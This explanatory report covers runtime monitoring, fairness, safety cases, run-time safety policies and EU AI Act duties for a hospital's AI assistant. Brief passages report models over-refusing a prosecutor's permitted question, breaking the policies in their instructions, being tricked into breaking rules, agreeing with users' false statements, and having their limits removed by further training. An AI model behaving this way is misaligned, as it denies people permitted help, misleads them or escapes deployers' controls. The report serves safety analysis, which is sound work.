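The 65.37% reduction is relative, calculated as (40.63 − 14.07)/40.63. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%, so the figures seem to count whole runs rather than single actions. The survey's completion rate of 80.4% is also relative. It is the 47.74% of tasks the agent completed with warnings divided by the 59.38% it completed without a monitor.

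The software learned from only 30 recorded runs per task. Wang and colleagues would have needed between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the setting and the strength of the guarantee, to guarantee with 95% confidence that its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the truth. The monitor helped in these simulations, but the result carries no formal guarantee.

Their driving results also need careful interpretation. At a threshold of 30%, the software warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms, but in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 70%, where the software also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

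### Why safe steps may not make a safe plan

Dantas and colleagues conclude that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only a single step or a few steps ahead. An agent usually chooses its later steps in response to what happens, so a monitor can't check them in advance. In the worst case, the risks of the steps also add up, as they do for safeguards, so a task of 30 steps that are each at least 99% safe may be only 70% safe.

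Steps that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose a patient asks the assistant to move her check-up from Wednesday to Friday. She confirms the cancellation, so the code allows it, but somebody else takes the last Friday slot before the assistant can book it. The patient now has no appointment, although the code permitted every action. A rule about the sequence would prevent this by requiring the assistant to reserve the new slot before it cancels the old one.

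Small changes to a check-up date can add up to a long delay. If the hospital forbids any move that delays a check-up by more than three days, five permitted moves could delay it by 15 days. The rule should limit the total delay from the date the surgeon chose.

If the steps are known beforehand, software can check the whole plan before the first action. According to Dantas and colleagues, verified systems have done this for plans of 5 to 30 actions, while long programming tasks may need hundreds. Wang and colleagues predict further ahead, but they assume the future depends only on the chosen yes-or-no facts. If those facts leave out something important, such as how many times the assistant has already moved an appointment, even unlimited data won't correct the prediction.

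Another approach enforces rules about the order of tool calls while the model writes each call, so that the finished call is permitted. Dantas and colleagues report that one such system, Agent-C, raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. However, Agent-C replaces one action at a time and doesn't replan the rest of the task.

### Fairness over repeated outputs

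Some fairness requirements also apply to a sequence. One picture of a surgeon can't show whether an image generator favours men, but 50 pictures can. Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, set limits for a particular concept, such as "successful business leader". They keep only the images that show the concept and a person whose group is recognisable. For each group *k*, they then set a limit *β*<sub>*k*</sub> and require that

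- group *k* appears at least once in the first *β*<sub>*k*</sub> of these images, and
- after each appearance, group *k* appears again within the next *β*<sub>*k*</sub> images.

The limits depend on the concept because a generator can be balanced for one concept and not for another. When Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for business leaders, both women and men kept reappearing within a limit of about 5. Women were much rarer in images of a "poor person", and the smallest limit those images met was between 13 and 20. Setting limits by concept also allows exemptions for historical scenes, where Gemini was criticized for varying the soldiers it depicted.

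Their enforcement algorithm intervenes only when a limit is close:

1. Give each group a counter that starts at its limit.
2. When a request arrives, check whether it concerns the concept and leaves the group open. If not, generate the image as usual and leave the counters unchanged.
3. If *k* groups all have a counter of *k*, choose one of them at random and add an instruction to show that group.
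4. Generate the image, reset the counter of the group it shows and subtract one from the others.

Step 3 leaves just enough time. If two groups must both appear in the next two images, the algorithm has to start with one of them now. For example, suppose the hospital generates pictures of patients for its leaflets, with three age groups and a limit of 5 for each. (The numbers and results are illustrative.)

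| Request | Added instruction | Person shown | Counters afterwards (child, adult, older person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 5, 5, 5 |
| A patient | None | Adult | 4, 5, 4 |
| A parking sign | None | – | 4, 5, 4 |
| A patient | None | Adult | 3, 5, 3 |
| A patient | None | Adult | 2, 5, 2 |
| A patient | Show an older person | Older person | 1, 4, 5 |
| A patient | Show a child | Child | 5, 3, 4 |

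The limits are loose. With *G* groups and the same limit *β* for each, the groups' long-run shares of the images can still differ by up to

1 − *G*/*β*

In the leaflet example the difference could be 40 percentage points, because adults could appear in 60% of the pictures and the other groups in 20% each. In Cheng and colleagues' example, with four groups and a limit of 50, it could be 92 points. Pictures don't count if the user named a group.

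The guarantee also assumes that software correctly recognises the relevant requests and the people shown, and that the generator follows the added instruction. Cheng and colleagues show one series of images that clearly improved, but they don't report how often enforcement failed. They leave a version based on averages for future work. Paul and Nandy's 2026 bias test comes closer to such a version, but it only measures differences and doesn't correct them.

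This kind of enforcement suits cases where several outputs are equally good. It would be wrong for the emergency filter, because the hospital can't block an English speaker's harmless message to make up for blocking a Spanish speaker's.

### Checking again and again

Suppose the pharmacists check a new sample of medication answers every week and test at the 5% level whether the assistant still meets the dose limit. If its true error rate is exactly at the limit, each test has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 52 independent tests at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

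1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup> ≈ 93%

As with the filters' settings, the hospital could divide the 5% among the 52 tests, which gives each about 0.1%. But it would then have to fix the number of tests in advance, and it would take longer to detect a real problem. Repeating an ordinary test every week on all the answers so far would still raise the chance of a false alarm, because each test is another opportunity for one.

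A *confidence sequence* is a series of ranges, one for each moment, that satisfies

Pr(the true rate lies in the range at every moment) ≥ 95%

A confidence sequence gives this assurance after every answer, so the pharmacists can check the results each time and stop whenever they like, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval gives it only for a single moment chosen in advance.

The hospital can build one from a running score. The score starts at 1, and the pharmacists multiply it by 4 for each wrong dose and by 0.997 for each right answer. These factors compare the limit of 0.1% with an error rate of 0.4%, which is roughly how often the assistant gave wrong doses before the hospital added the dose filter:

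0.004/0.001 = 4 and 0.996/0.999 ≈ 0.997

As long as the true rate stays within the limit, the score is not expected to grow, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Three wrong doses in the first 200 answers would bring the score to about 35 and raise an alarm, while three in the first 500 would bring it to only about 14. The same kind of calculation can be run for other possible error rates, and those the data have not ruled out form the confidence sequence.

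If the dose filter failed completely on the first day, the score would take about 1,400 answers on average to reach 20. If the filter failed later, detection could take much longer. After 10,000 answers with only five wrong doses, the score would have fallen to about one ten-billionth and would need more than 10,000 further answers to recover. A common remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The monitor then detects later changes sooner, but it will eventually raise a false alarm, so the hospital has to decide how often it can accept one.

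The calculation also needs correct labels for a random sample of answers. If the pharmacists checked only answers that patients complained about, the score would greatly overstate the error rate.

### When earlier evidence stops applying

Test results are specific to the application and the people who used it in the test. If the hospital opens a children's clinic, parents will start asking about doses for children, which the old test questions may not cover. Patients may also find new uses even if the software doesn't change, such as pasting in blood test results and asking what they mean. Both changes violate the exchangeability assumption that the filters' thresholds rely on.

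A change of model is harder to notice. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a model that another company can update without notice. Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, but a model that a hospital rents may change while the hospital is using it. New instructions, new tools and new documents to search can also change the model's behaviour.

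The hospital should ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. It can also send the assistant the same 200 questions every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. A sudden change in the length or wording of the answers may reveal an update, but the questions are a poor test of whether the new model is safe. If the update caused one additional wrong dose in every 1,000 answers, a set of 200 questions would have only about an 18% chance of revealing even one such error.

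Model updates can make monitors outdated too. Wang and colleagues' software learns its probabilities from runs recorded before deployment and doesn't update them during use. If a new model behaves differently, the software's predictions will still describe the old one.

### Keeping track of what to renew

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee and colleagues divide it into three parts. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as that the assistant meets the dose limit. *Evidence* is an established fact, such as a test result, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument also brings out what the evidence assumes, in the way that an assume-guarantee contract does for a component. For the hospital, part of the safety case could look like this:

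| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim | Renew the evidence when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant meets the dose limit | 3,000 test answers without a wrong dose | The questions resemble those patients ask, and the whole application answered them | The model, its instructions, the dose filter, the leaflets or the mix of questions changes |
| The assistant opens only the logged-in patient's record | Review and tests of the code that checks every request | No request can bypass the code | The login, the records system or the code changes |
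| False-block rates in English and Spanish differ by at most 2 points | Labelled harmless messages in both languages | The messages resemble those patients send | A filter changes, or patients start writing differently |

If the supplier updates the main model, the hospital has to repeat the dose test. It can keep the evidence for the record rule, since that rule doesn't depend on what the model requests. The evidence on false blocks is also still valid if the filters use separate models that haven't changed. Without such a table, the hospital would have to repeat every test or guess which results were still valid.

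Lee and colleagues want developers to update the safety case with each new test and monitoring result. They describe earlier work on *dynamic safety cases*, which link claims to live measurements. The pharmacists' running score could be the live measurement for the dose limit. An alarm would then mark the claim as unsupported even if nobody had noticed a change in the model.

The approach draws on a review of 112 studies and is illustrated with a government system that evaluates tenders. This makes it a reasonable way to organise evidence, but doesn't show that applications with safety cases cause less harm. A safety case also won't prompt a new test when a dependency changes if its writers overlooked that dependency. For example, the hospital might record the version of the main model but forget that the judge screening its test answers is also a rented model, which the supplier can change.

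Renewing evidence takes time, so the hospital should decide in advance what the assistant may do in the meantime. After an unannounced update, it could still answer questions about visits and book appointments through the existing checks. But it would link to the leaflets instead of stating doses until the pharmacists had repeated their test.

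## Can one general-purpose model meet every application's requirements?

The developer that rents its model to the hospital also rents it to banks, schools and game studios. If the developer could make the model safe and fair for all of them, the hospital would have much less to test. Anthis and colleagues argue that a developer can't do this for fairness, because a change that makes a model fairer in one application can make it less useful in another.

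### Why fairness doesn't carry over

A bank can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants, although other columns may still reveal gender. Developers can't do even that with the text they use to train language models. In an example sentence from Anthis and colleagues, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the sentence. Replacing it with "a country" keeps the grammar but loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Other traces of a person's background are harder to find. For example, people of lower social status tend to use "I" more often, and Spanish and German nouns have genders.

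Language models also serve many more populations than an ordinary prediction program does. A court can test a program that predicts reoffending on defendants from its own district. But the text used to train a language model isn't a database of people, so it is unclear which population the model should treat fairly.

Uses also differ in who deserves fair treatment. If someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, fairness may mean giving each shop a reasonable chance of attracting a visitor. If the user asks how to roast coffee, the chatbot may take its answer from websites the user never visits, so fairness to those websites can't mean sharing visitors among them.

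Removing information from a model for one application can make it less useful for another. A bank may want a model that ignores gender, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen et al., 2025) describes a similar conflict over race. If a developer changes a model so that it never produces racist language, the model may no longer be able to find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from a house. A model stripped of every attribute that is sensitive in any application would have too little information to be useful for any of them.

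Earlier attempts to remove bias also achieved less than they seemed to. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. One set built from news articles linked "computer programmer" with men and "homemaker" with women. Researchers removed the gender component, but a later study found that the embeddings of words with similar gender stereotypes were still close together, so the correction had mostly hidden the bias.

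### A proof about data that several users share

Anthis and colleagues draw on a mathematical result from *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021), in which Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues study *representations*, or transformed versions of data. Other researchers had hoped that a regulator could clean a dataset once and that any classifier built on the cleaned version would then be fair. For the cleaning to protect people from a user who wants to discriminate, every classifier that the cleaned data allow would have to be fair.

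The first result concerns demographic parity, under which a filter stops the same share of each group's messages. If a filter stops some messages and passes others, there must be a message from one group that it stops and a message from the other group that it passes. In a clinic where everyone in the first group sends the stopped message and everyone in the second group sends the passed one, the filter stops all of the first group's messages and none of the second's. Therefore, only filters that stop everything or nothing satisfy demographic parity in every population.

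Real populations are less extreme, but the same problem can occur. Suppose the hospital's filter stops every message that mentions a symptom, and 10% of messages in both English and Spanish do so. The hospital then opens a second site, where Spanish speakers mostly come for eye tests and ask about times and parking. If only 3% of their messages mention a symptom, compared with 10% of the English ones, the same filter no longer satisfies demographic parity. (These rates are illustrative.)

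Lechner and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a bank branch with 80 loan applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The example is slightly misleading, because a change in the sizes of the groups doesn't by itself change the share of each group that a classifier accepts. A classifier that accepts equal shares of both groups in the dataset may not do so at the branch if the applicants from a group differ from that group's members in the dataset, as they often will at a local branch.

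The second result concerns two tasks for the same people. Suppose the hospital gives its departments two facts about each patient: whether she needs urgent care and whether she will miss her appointment. Suppose also that both facts are always correct. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Need urgent care | 20 | 50 |
| Will miss their appointment | 30 | 30 |
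| Both | 6 | 15 |

A department that has to predict missed appointments could base its predictions on the wrong fact, either carelessly or in order to discriminate. For example, if it flagged the urgent patients, it would flag 20% of the English speakers who will miss their appointment and 50% of the Spanish speakers who will miss theirs, which violates equalised odds.

Lechner and colleagues prove that if two tasks differ and at least one has unequal base rates across groups, no representation of the data can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also prevent every unfair classifier. This is because the groups would need equal error rates and equal positive predictive values for neither task's labels to be an unfair predictor of the other's, and unequal base rates make that impossible. The theorem omits a trivial exception, in which one task is the exact opposite of the other.

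*Fair Representation* (2021) gives more reason for hope about tasks that nobody has specified yet. It describes an ideal representation that satisfies seven measures of group fairness exactly, but it can exist only when the impossibility theorem doesn't apply, as when the groups have equal base rates. Otherwise, the paper offers only approximate fairness.

Lechner and colleagues also show that nobody can judge whether a single piece of information is fair without knowing what other information accompanies it. For instance, adding race could help correct a model that judges medical need by healthcare costs and so underestimates the needs of Black patients. But if the model already has thorough medical test results, adding race may only give a malicious user a way to treat equally ill people differently.

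### What the argument leaves possible

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't develop their argument mathematically and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the difficulties. Lechner and colleagues do prove their results, but for the worst case, which allows for any population and a user who might want to discriminate. Demographic parity is possible when the designer of a representation knows the population.

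The hospital knows who its patients are and wants to treat them fairly, which makes it what Lechner and colleagues call a *fairness-driven* user. Such a user needs only one fair and accurate classifier to exist, so extra information can never make its task harder. But extra information can only give a malicious user more ways to discriminate. A developer that leaves information about gender in its model therefore helps both the hospital and an employer who wants to reject women.

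A language model can also act as different classifiers when given different instructions, sorting patients' messages in one application and loan applications in another. Each deployer can measure fairness among the people it serves. The argument therefore doesn't show that the hospital's assistant must be unfair, but it does give a strong reason to distrust a developer who promises that any application built on its model will be fair.

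Anthis and colleagues suggest that this flexibility may offer a solution, since a model might one day follow a general instruction to be fair in the context where it is used. They cite a 2023 study in which simply telling models to avoid harmful outputs produced impressive results on tests of bias. They also warn that a model that enforces fairness could reinforce its own blind spots.

### Supplying the policy at run time

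The main reply to the argument is that developers can leave the information in the model and tell it which behaviour is acceptable in each application. The simplest way is through the deployer's standing instructions, often called the system prompt. Some developers train their models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which these instructions take priority over the user's. The assistant should then refuse a patient's request to ignore the hospital's rules.

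*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such instructions are enough to change a model's standard of safety. Its *safety configs* are policies written in ordinary language. One, for a game studio, allows blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. Another, for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, forbids alcohol. When a user under the publisher's policy asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, a model trained to follow such policies wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea.

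Adding the policy to the instructions of existing models helped only modestly. A third policy, for a public prosecutor, allows discussion of why an attacker chose particular victims, but a model given this policy and five sample answers still refused to discuss why all the victims in a case were male students of colour. Adding policies and sample answers even lowered the overall score of GPT-4o mini, which the researchers believed had learned an instruction hierarchy.

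They therefore trained models to follow policies, in these steps:

1. Define eight kinds of risk, such as violence and breaches of privacy.
2. Write policies that each allow a different combination of these risks.
3. Pair each training question with several policies, so that the same question is acceptable under some and not under others.
4. Collect several answers. Give an answer a large penalty for forbidden content, a medium one for not answering and a small one for risky content that the policy allows.
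5. Train the model to prefer answers with low penalties and no forbidden content.

To evaluate the result, other models rated how helpful each answer was, *h*, from 0 to 1, and whether it complied with the policy, *f*, as 1 or −1. The overall score is

average of *h* × *f*

A refusal scores 0, and a helpful answer with forbidden content scores below 0. The table gives results for eight policies and 3,200 questions. The unfamiliar policies involve weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers left out of training.

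| | Helpful and allowed, familiar policies | Helpful but forbidden, familiar policies | Helpful and allowed, unfamiliar policies | Helpful but forbidden, unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the policy | 32.8% | 0.8% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o after partial training | 55.7% | 13.3% | 50.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the policy and five sample answers | 28.6% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
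| Llama 3.1 8B after full training | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| The same, checking its own answers | 45.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% |

Training made the models far more useful, but they also gave more forbidden answers. The overall score doesn't show this trade-off because a helpful allowed answer offsets a helpful forbidden one, which a hospital wouldn't accept if the forbidden answer gave a dangerous dose. The fully trained Llama model scored 0.41, while the version that checked its own answers scored 0.37, even though it gave about 40% fewer forbidden answers to questions under familiar policies.

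People also judged the fully trained model on 200 requests under five detailed policies. It gave helpful, allowed answers to 77% and helpful but forbidden ones to 8%. It had more trouble with requests that a policy only partly allowed, such as one for a scene with both a sword fight and sex. The hospital's patients may also send mixed requests, such as asking to move an appointment and asking for a diagnosis in the same message.

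These models are old, and many of the 3,200 questions came from attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the percentages can't be used to predict how a current model would behave at a hospital. But Hong and colleagues and *SafePyramid* both found in 2026 that newer models also break the policies in their instructions. Even a model that always followed its instructions couldn't follow two rules that contradict each other.

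A deployer can also supply a policy to a learned guardrail. An ordinary classifier learns one definition of harm from labelled examples, so a new definition requires new labels and more training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead reads the deployer's written policy along with the message and reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. The hospital could change a sentence in the policy and use the new version immediately.

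This flexibility doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the tests by Gehrmann and colleagues, giving ShieldGemma a description of financial risks made it block far more ordinary questions. Whenever the hospital changes the policy, it needs to measure misses and false blocks again on labelled messages.

A policy in the model's instructions is most useful for requirements that need judgement, such as tone. The hospital should enforce its record rule in code, which is easier to do for an assistant with a few fixed tools than for a general-purpose agent.

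### Limits that no customer may change

A model that followed any policy would also follow one written by a criminal. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that only authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, may submit a policy. The developer reviews the policy, changes it if necessary and gives the company's users access to the adapted model.

A developer with thousands of customers may not have time to review every customer's policy, and a model cannot verify a claim in its instructions that the customer is a licensed laboratory. Developers therefore have good reason to keep some limits fixed, especially when the possible harm is severe, hard to undo and likely to affect people who have no say in the policy. Examples include limits on sexual images of children and on instructions for making biological weapons.

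Fixed limits can obstruct legitimate work, as the prosecutor's example shows. A poison centre may need information about lethal doses that a developer would rather not give to the public. Here, a reviewed exception for one customer seems better than removing the limit for everyone.

Someone who can train a model further can also remove the limits built into it. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to rarely refuse, and its score on a general test of conversation fell only from 9.03 to 8.98 out of 10. Even with the policy in its instructions, the altered model gave helpful but forbidden answers to 24% of questions under familiar policies. A developer that rents out its model can refuse to train it to remove limits, but one that publishes the model for download has much less control over how others train it.

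### Who can supply which evidence?

McDermid and colleagues distinguish *upstream* safety, which is work on a model's general abilities, from *downstream* safety, which is work on a system in its setting. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they approach it. The manufacturer can't tell which of these protections matters most just by measuring the robot's strength.

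Car engineers have a method for analysing a part without knowing which car it will go into, but it is difficult in practice. One of the researchers advised on a flat electric motor that could drive a single wheel or an axle, in several arrangements. Analysing all its possible uses was harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a developer can't hope to analyse them all.

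The developer can still help by describing the kinds of error its model tends to make. McDermid and colleagues suggest the deployer could then work out how each might appear in its own application. For example, if engineers know that an AI system performs worse in unfamiliar surroundings, they can check whether road signs in Germany differ in meaning or size from those in France. If the hospital's developer reports that its model tends to agree with users' false statements, the hospital can test how the model responds when a patient insists that her doctor told her to double her dose. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and say it needs further research.

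Their comparison also shows how differently the two fields approach failure. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations, whereas attempts to trick language models into breaking their rules often succeed in tens of percent of cases. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the application. Tricking the hospital's model into requesting a forbidden cancellation does little harm because the booking code rejects the request, but tricking it into stating a wrong dose is more serious.

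Raman and colleagues divide the work in a similar way for fairness. They set no maximum gap between groups, because the right limit depends on the use, but they want the companies that supply models to study how development decisions affect fairness later and to disclose which organisations use their models. This disclosure could reveal harms that no deployer would find by testing its own application. For example, if employers, schools and landlords all use the same model, it may reject the same person everywhere.

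Deployers should disclose which groups use the application, what they use it for and what it does with their past conversations. They should also evaluate it before and after release, using both real and invented data, and have both their own staff and outsiders test it. These methods find different problems. If a hospital deploys the application, a patient may report an insulting reply, but one who gives up after the application wrongly blocks a request probably won't report anything, so the hospital also has to examine its logs.

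The table applies this division of work to the hospital.

| Subject | What the developer can supply | What the hospital can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | The kinds of error the model tends to make | Which of them could harm a patient |
| Language | Which languages the training data cover well | How its patients actually write |
| Tests | How well the model resists misuse | How often the whole application gives a wrong dose |
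| Fairness | How training choices affect different groups | Which patients wait longer or give up |
| Changes | Notice of new versions | New clinics, leaflets and kinds of user |

Raman and colleagues don't yet ask companies to disclose their training data, partly because nobody knows well enough how to interpret it. But some of this information would be useful now, according to McDermid and colleagues, because two models with the same training data will probably have similar weaknesses. The hospital can't judge whether a second model is a good check on the first unless it knows how much their training data overlaps. A developer could at least say whether the two models share a source, without publishing the data.

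Disclosure also has drawbacks. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that recording which groups people belong to may expose noncitizens or gay patients to surveillance, and that transparency doesn't guarantee anyone will act. A hospital could publish every test result and still do nothing about a filter that blocks Spanish speakers four times as often. So the hospital also needs its own limits, which it can set because it knows its purpose and its patients.

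### Should rules target models or uses?

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators should usually target uses of AI rather than models. A program that screens tenants and one that scores borrowers raise similar questions about discrimination and explanation, so one law can cover both. But the same language model might write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. These uses have little in common except the model, so a rule for the model has to rely on technical features such as its size or the amount of computing used to train it.

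Those features predict harm poorly. A rule based on the amount of computing used could miss a program that needs little computing but spreads false information, and could cover a large climate model that harms nobody. Companies can also change their methods to avoid such a rule. When the European Union regulated crops altered by one genetic technique, seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be just as risky.

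Testing the model instead doesn't fully solve this problem. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators of a program with one task know what to measure, which inputs to cover and how to repeat each other's tests. Evaluators don't know these things when a model's use is still unknown. Even when two deployers use a model for the same task, their instructions and additional training may lead to different results.

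However, they accept rules for the technology itself when a rule about its uses would be impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They suggest that this could justify requiring image generators to filter out sexual images of real people. Such images cause harm immediately and are hard to remove. These conditions resemble a developer's reasons for keeping some limits fixed.

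Raman and colleagues also want regulation to apply to systems rather than only to models, so the disagreement with them is smaller than it first appears. The main difference is that they would require model suppliers to provide information however the model is used. This seems necessary even for laws that regulate particular uses. If a regulator holds the hospital responsible for wrong doses, the hospital needs to know about the model's weaknesses and updates, and a single hospital has little power to demand this information from a large developer. Wang and colleagues don't want to exempt developers either, because a few companies control the models that many others depend on.

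Responsibility after an accident is harder to divide. In American product law, the maker of a part is usually liable only if the part was defective, its integration made it defective, or the maker was substantially involved in the integration. This rule works when a court can separate the part from the product. But if a company trains a rented model further and adds its own instructions and tools, the court may struggle to determine whose change led to a harmful answer. Clear records of each version and change would help both the hospital and the court.

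### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act regulates both AI models and their uses. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and inform the companies that build on them about the models' abilities and limits. The Act adds duties for models that pose a systemic risk, and presumes such a risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Wang and colleagues criticise this kind of threshold.

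Under the EU AI Act, most duties for an application depend on its *intended purpose*, the use that the provider specifies. An application is high-risk if it is part of certain products that other EU safety laws cover or, with some exceptions, if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The high-risk duties have been postponed and will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for the products.

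The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test it and document it, and the deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and arrange human oversight. Raman and colleagues note that an early draft required the data for such systems to be complete and free of errors. The final version requires this only to the best extent possible. It also requires the data to represent people "sufficiently", and what counts as sufficient again depends on the use.

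The Act's categories don't quite match the ordinary meanings of developer and deployer. If the hospital builds its assistant on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name, it is probably both the provider and the deployer of the system, while the model's developer is the provider of the model only. If the hospital buys a finished assistant from a software company, that company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

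A deployer can become a provider by changing a system's purpose. Suppose the hospital buys an assistant for booking appointments and then uses it to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Emergency triage is listed as a high-risk purpose, so under Article 25 the hospital would take over the provider's duties. The software company would normally have to cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The hospital should check the contract before it changes the purpose, or it may have to prove the safety of a system it can't fully inspect.

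The assistant's purpose may also change without the hospital deciding to change it. The patient with the sore calf only wanted to move a check-up, but the assistant's reply in effect triaged her. Writing "for bookings only" in the documentation may affect the assistant's legal category, but it won't stop patients from describing their symptoms, so the hospital still has to test how the assistant handles such messages.
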